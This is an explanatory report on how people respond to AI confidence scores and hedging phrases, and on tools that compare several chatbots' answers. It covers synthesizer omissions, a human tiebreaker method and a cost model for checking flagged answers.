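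Scores for each step also reduced outside checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. People who saw scores searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), while those who saw no scores showed no significant difference. This did not make their answers more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search.

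The three displays differed in appearance, method and level of detail, so the study can't show which of these differences caused the effects. The researchers also didn't correct the overconfidence that current methods produce in the scores, and more accurate scores might have helped more.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A phrase contains less information than any of these scores, but it helped people more in a very similar experiment. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight medical questions of the same type. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and again half were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the share of questions people got right.

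| What people saw | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without a phrase | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person phrase significantly raised overall accuracy. Most of the gain came from less over-reliance, without a matching rise in under-reliance. The impersonal phrase had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. A notice that "the models disagree" is closer to the impersonal phrase, so it may also be a weaker warning than "I'm not sure".

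The researchers had attached the phrases to answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrase probably helped people by making them check, since it could not have shown them which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, this group was right 44% of the time, which suggests the phrases made them more careful in general.

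A phrase that makes people more cautious in general helps when an AI is wrong half the time and the answer is easy to look up. The same phrase could do more harm than good if the AI were more accurate or the answer were hard to look up. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as those who saw the phrases.

This may also explain why the numerical scores of Villavicencio and colleagues did not raise accuracy. Their participants were already less complacent, so there was less for a warning to correct. Even without scores, they reported using a web search for about half of the questions, compared with 19% of those who saw Copilot's answers without a phrase.

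In ordinary use, a model chooses its own phrases to express confidence, and they are not very reliable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The figure was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, so a reader who learns how far to trust "certainly" in one language may be misled in another.

### When the score itself is wrong

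A panel's score can be high for a wrong answer if the models share the mistake, or low for a right answer if weaker models contradict it.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to both. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each, then see an AI's suggestion and decide whether to change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label matched the AI's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the AI had high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

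People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with confidence labels that fit the advice, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People who had started with a wrong answer usually corrected it when right advice was labelled high confidence, but usually kept it when the label was low confidence. Wrong advice also misled more people when it was labelled high confidence than when it was labelled low.

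These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not that they can judge whether the labels are accurate. The apt labels were perfect, which no real score is. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles. Participants rated the advice with apt labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but it is unlikely that they knew which labels to ignore.

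Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied smaller and more realistic errors. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI that was right 70% of the time gave advice and stated its confidence as a percentage, which averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of people using the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those using the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time. On the next 30 photographs, people took the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the well-calibrated AI's 57% and the underconfident AI's 40%. Advice from the well-calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage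 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one, although all three gave equally accurate advice.

Shared errors can easily make a panel overconfident by a similar amount. In the earlier examples with two chatbots that are each 80% accurate, a tool that ignored the overlap in their errors would display 94% instead of the correct 86% whenever they agreed, and a user would be unlikely to notice.

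Warning people about the score does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault, but they lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its percentages. Compared with the first experiment, people with the overconfident AI over-relied on it less and under-relied on it more. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, neither significantly better than before. Warning users that a panel's models may share errors could likewise lead them to discount the answer instead of adjusting the number.

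### Better judgement or a change in reliance

The freezing forecasts are the clearest case of a display improving people's judgement, because those who saw a probability acted more often when they should and less often when they shouldn't. Confidence labels can also improve judgement, but only as far as the labels are accurate. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" made people more accurate because they relied less on a poor AI, but it did not help them tell which answers were wrong. Scores for whole answers, steps and words changed agreement, checking or self-confidence but barely changed accuracy. The hurricane studies tested comprehension. They support showing separate tracks instead of a cone to avoid one misreading, but they do not show that people make better decisions with separate tracks.

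For a panel, this favours a number that someone has checked against results. A statement such as "When these five models split 3 to 2 on questions like this, the majority is right 65% of the time" would be much closer to a freezing forecast than "60% agree" is. Calculating that figure requires an answer key for similar questions, and someone would need to update it whenever one of the models changed.

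## Tools that compare several models, and what to do when the models split

Commercial comparison tools take a simpler approach, describing in words where the models agree and differ and leaving users to decide how much weight to give a disagreement.

### From prompt to screen

The AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026. According to the news site CIOL, it sends the user's question to three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate synthesizer model reads the three replies, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer, noting where the models agree and diverge. Three is a reasonable number, since panels of three helped people on some tasks and panels of five added no further benefit. At launch, the tool was available only to Perplexity Max subscribers on the web. The newsletter writer lucijatomsic gave the price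 as $200 a month or $2,000 a year.

Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with Council, a mode of its Researcher agent. The user opens Researcher in the Copilot app, picks "Model Council" from the model menu and types a question. A GPT model and a Claude model then each research it and write a complete report. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) explains that a judge model reads both reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree, where they diverge and what each adds that the other doesn't. According to Microsoft's help page, users need a Copilot licence and a place in Frontier, the company's early-access program. Their organisation's administrator must also allow Anthropic's models.

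Microsoft's launch post gives test results only for Critique, a feature launched the same day as Council, in which one model drafts a report and another revises it. Critique scored 7 points higher than the best earlier system on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, and was more factually accurate than Researcher with a single model. But Critique's users get one finished report and never see the models disagree. Because Critique is Researcher's default, anyone who wants to see a disagreement has to choose Council.

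According to CIOL, Perplexity's main claim is that users can move faster when the models agree and should investigate further when they don't. Investigating disagreements is sound advice, but whether agreement justifies moving faster depends on how often the three models make the same errors. The launch coverage includes no figure for that.

### Three ways to show the answers

Suppose a drug company recalls a medicine because of an impurity. One chatbot repeats the company's explanation, that the impurity came from a supplier's solvent. Another repeats the finding of government investigators, who traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The example comes from *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a paper on summaries of several documents. A comparison tool could show this conflict in three ways:

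| Design | What the user sees | What the user must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers side by side | Both explanations, each somewhere in a long answer | Read both answers and notice the clash | The user skims past it or picks the better-written answer |
| A summary that marks conflicts | A note that the models disagree about the source of the impurity | Decide how to settle the conflict | The synthesizer misses the conflict, takes a side or reports a conflict that doesn't exist |
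| A merged answer | One explanation | Nothing, as far as the user can tell | The user never learns that the models disagreed |

Showing full answers leaves nothing out, but they can take a long time to read. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the DRACO tasks, and Claude Opus 5's answers averaged 5,333 words. Two answers of that length would take about 45 minutes to read. A non-expert who reads both still has to work out which differences matter, and is likely to judge by fluency, as readers of the Nobel passages did.

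A summary that marks conflicts saves most of that work and suits non-experts best, if the model that writes it is reliable. Microsoft's Council keeps both full reports alongside its cover letter, so users can check whether the letter describes them fairly. Few people are likely to check, since the letter is meant to save them from reading the reports.

Merged answers are the quickest to read and the riskiest. OneAnswerAI, a recent mobile app, combines replies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, a promotional article by Foroudian from November 2026, describes a layer that flags disagreements and accepts only information the models agree on. Such a filter would remove some invented facts, but it would also let through any error the models share and remove a correct statement that only one of them made.

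### When the synthesizer gets it wrong

In the recall example, a language model wrote the summary from several documents. The summary gave the supplier's solvent as the source of the impurity and left out the investigators' finding, so readers would not have known that anyone disputed the company's account.

Other tests suggest that such omissions are common when nobody asks the model to look for conflicts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two incompatible answers to a question, each a person's name, in a longer text and asked models the question. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one name and did not mention the other. The prompt had asked for the full name only, which did little to encourage caveats. But when the researchers removed that instruction in some tests, the models still failed to report most of the conflicts.

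A synthesizer in a comparison tool has instructions to report conflicts, so it should do better. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of how accounts of history differ, found that models preserved more of the conflict between sources when the prompt told them to. For example, if one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, the summary should report both.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) shows how a developer could test for this failure. In one of its cases, a memo lists an event for 28 October at 10 am, but according to a website notice, the organisers have moved it to 29 October at 3 pm. A reply scores 1 if it reports both dates and 0 if it gives only one. Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reports a test of this kind in its launch material.

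Wu and colleagues measured how much a synthesizer leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered the 100 DRACO tasks without searching the web. Grok 4.6 then organised the three answers into notes and wrote a final answer from the notes. The benchmark lists points that a good answer should make, so the researchers could count how many of the points in the three answers also appeared in the final one.

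| Models that made the point | Points in the final answer, written from notes | Points in the final answer, merged in one step |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |

The merged answers left out about half of the good points that only one model made. This is worrying for anyone who relies on merged answers for warnings, because a dissent in a panel of three usually comes from a single model. But the study did not count conflicts, and a synthesizer might treat contradictions as more important than extra details and keep more of them.

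The merged answers scored 71.0 out of 100 and the best single model, Claude Opus 5, scored 70.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two models scored 64.8 and 62.7, so merging would help a user who did not know which model to choose, but not one who already used the best.

A synthesizer can also report the conflict and settle it wrongly. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a majority vote with a judge model that chose an answer after reading the reasoning behind each one. Across four systems of cooperating models, the vote was right 56.0% to 56.7% of the time and the judge 55.5% to 56.2%. The judge could overrule a wrong majority, but it evidently lost at least as many correct answers elsewhere as it gained that way. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

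A majority vote also discards right answers that only one model finds. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) had four agents, all running on the same model, answer hard questions by different methods. On a test of visual puzzles, one agent solved 14% of the tasks that the other three had all missed, although it was less accurate on average. For questions with short answers, their synthesizer compared the agents' reasoning instead of counting votes, which gives a right answer from a single agent some chance of being kept. However, removing some agents could raise accuracy, because their answers had interfered with the synthesis.

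Yang and colleagues tried to train the judge to be less biased toward the majority answer. They gave it examples in which the number of supporters did not indicate which answer was right, and had it compare answers at the step where their reasoning first diverged. When only a minority was right, the trained judge picked the right answer 65% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 82% on competition problems, although the second figure may be based on as few as 11 cases.

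There seem to be no measurements of how often synthesizers report conflicts that don't exist. They could easily do so when two answers differ only in precision or give figures for different years. One safeguard is to define "conflict" in the instructions. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs the model not to count variations in detail as conflicts.

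A related fault is expressing more doubt than the answers warrant. One DRACO task asked about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans on a budget of €15,000. Gemini and Claude both got full marks for the part about whether the budget was enough, but the final answer dwelt on uncertainty about that question and scored 1 out of 4. Someone who read only the final answer might have assumed the models' answers were less certain than they were.

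### What is known about the people who use them

No user study of Perplexity's Model Council or Microsoft's Council appears to exist, so nobody outside the companies can say whether either tool helps people get right answers more often.

The closest evidence comes from *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a research prototype that sends a question to up to four chatbots and merges similar passages. The prototype colours any passage that appears in only one model's answer, and lets the user switch between versions where the models' answers differ on the same point. Eighteen people (average age 25) did 12 tasks with the prototype and 12 by moving between browser tabs and combining the answers themselves.

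| Measure | Browser tabs | LLMartini |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.40 minutes | 2.59 minutes |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 59.7 | 40.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 49.7 | 75.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the study did not measure whether the answers were correct. A task was finished when the participant had a merged result they found acceptable, so a tool that made people accept wrong answers sooner would have produced the same time savings. The times also excluded waiting for the models to respond.

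Some participants said that LLMartini dropped details when it merged long answers, so they had to go back to the originals. Others used it as a quality filter and trusted passages that several models had in common. The interface encourages this by leaving shared passages uncoloured, which Shi and colleagues intended as a sign of reliability. In an earlier one-week trial with 19 other people, users also liked surprising points that only one model raised, and said these made the whole answer seem more reliable. But such a point may be a valuable insight or an invention, and a non-expert has little way to tell which.

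Shi and colleagues surveyed 383 people with an average age of 24, and 93% said they used two or more models, though they may not compare the answers to check them. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Comparing several chatbots was one of the two least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. A tool that compares models automatically could therefore reach many people who would not do it themselves.

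Telling users that several models agree could lead them to skip better checks. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high confidence label to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she would not need to. A user could easily read "all three models agree" in the same way. Some uncertainty displays have reduced how often people looked things up.

More checking may not lead to more correct answers. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four tasks with a search engine and a chatbot. Those who used only the chatbot hardly checked anything, but across all 88 sessions the correlation between checking and answering correctly was 0.03. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and people may have checked more when the question was hard, which could hide a benefit. Even so, a tool that prompts people to check answers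 also has to help them do it well.

### What to do after a split

The right response depends on why the models disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts conflicts between search results by cause, because each cause needs a different kind of answer. Its categories also work for conflicts between chatbots. The table uses the paper's example questions on transport, marriage and fasting.

| Why the answers differ | Example | What the user can do |
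|---|---|---|
| The question covers several cases | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Name the city and the time of day, and ask again |
| One answer is out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Ask each chatbot for the date of its figure, then check a current list |
| Researchers or the public are divided | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Ask a doctor, or hold off |
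| One answer is simply wrong | What was the score of a basketball game? | Look up the league's record |

A user won't always know which row applies. Rewording the question is a sensible first step, because it takes a minute and can rule out ambiguity. If the answers still conflict, the next step is to check a primary source, meaning the record, law or product page that the answers are supposed to reflect. The user has to open it, because chatbots can link to websites that are fake or don't exist, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees found.

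Withholding judgement is often the easiest response. A patient who takes the recalled medicine does not need to know whether the impurity came from a supplier or from the Ohio plant, because either way the useful advice is not to stop taking it without talking to a doctor. Before trying to resolve a disagreement, users can ask whether they would act differently if the other answer were right.

Sometimes waiting has its own drawbacks, or no source settles the question, and the best option is to ask someone who knows more. Some evidence suggests that showing this person only the question works better than showing them the conflicting answers and asking which is right.

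### Letting a second person decide

*Beyond AI advice* calls its tiebreaker method the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and if their answers differ, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies. The others covered deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews, predictions of rearrest, and the sentiment of beer and book reviews. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged a case without AI help, worked out which decisions the tree would have produced, and compared these with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

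The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Most of the gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Right after seeing AI advice | Right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

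People's reluctance to change their answers hurt them more when the AI was right than it helped them when the AI was wrong. Across all cases, the tree gained about 7.8 percentage points in the top row (21% × 37 points) and lost about 4.3 in the bottom row.

With the tree, no one person has to resolve the conflict. Someone who has given an answer and then sees a different one from the AI has to judge which is more likely to be right, and people do this badly. The second person only has to answer the original question and has no earlier answer to defend.

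That person does need some ability. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

P = ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the first person is right but the AI is wrong, and the reverse. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right for the tree to give the right answer. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right about 83% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives about 69% for those rates, so following the AI alone would be much better.

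The researchers also tested 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was more accurate than 11 of these and less accurate than three, all on the hotel reviews.

These results come from recombining past decisions, so they do not show how the tree would work in a clinic or an office. The tree also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it cannot catch a mistake that the first person and the AI both make. The study did not test two chatbots that disagree with each other, but the same reasoning would suggest asking a knowledgeable friend the original question before mentioning either chatbot's answer. The friend's answer will add little if the friend knows no more about the subject than the user.

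### When a check is worth its price

Checking a flagged answer is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the value of the resources it uses. If a check uses resources worth c, an error does harm H, and a flagged answer is wrong with probability q, checking is worthwhile when qH is greater than c, or when q is greater than c/H. This assumes that the check always finds and corrects the error.

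Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to answer 1,000 product questions a year. Checking an answer on the manufacturer's website costs $10 in staff time, and a wrong answer costs $40 in returned goods, so checking saves money when the chance of an error is above 25%. As in the earlier example, the chatbot gets 200 answers wrong, and a warning score with an AUROC of 0.73 flags 254 answers, 100 of them wrong. A flagged answer then has a 39% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one 13%.

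| Policy | Cost of checks | Harm from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Check flagged answers | $2,540 | $4,000 | $6,540 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Checking only the flagged answers is the best of the three policies here because an error costs between about $25 and $75. If an error cost less, even the flagged answers would not be worth checking. If it cost more, the shop should check every answer, because the unflagged ones would still contain too many expensive mistakes.

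A better chatbot shifts this range upwards. If it gets only 50 answers wrong and the warning score is as good as before, a flagged answer has a 12% chance of being wrong. The shop should then stop checking flagged answers when a mistake would cost $40. The warning is now useful when a mistake costs between about $83 and $317. For someone asking about a medicine or a contract, a mistake may well cost more than that, and they should check the answer whether or not the models agree.

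Checks also fail, and if the manufacturer's website settles only 80% of the errors, the break-even chance rises from 25% to 31%. The warning may also cost money. With the original chatbot, checking flagged answers saves the shop $1,460 a year, or $1.46 per question. If a comparison tool gave warnings of the same quality for $200 a month, the shop would have to ask about 137 questions a month to recover the price, and it asks about 83.
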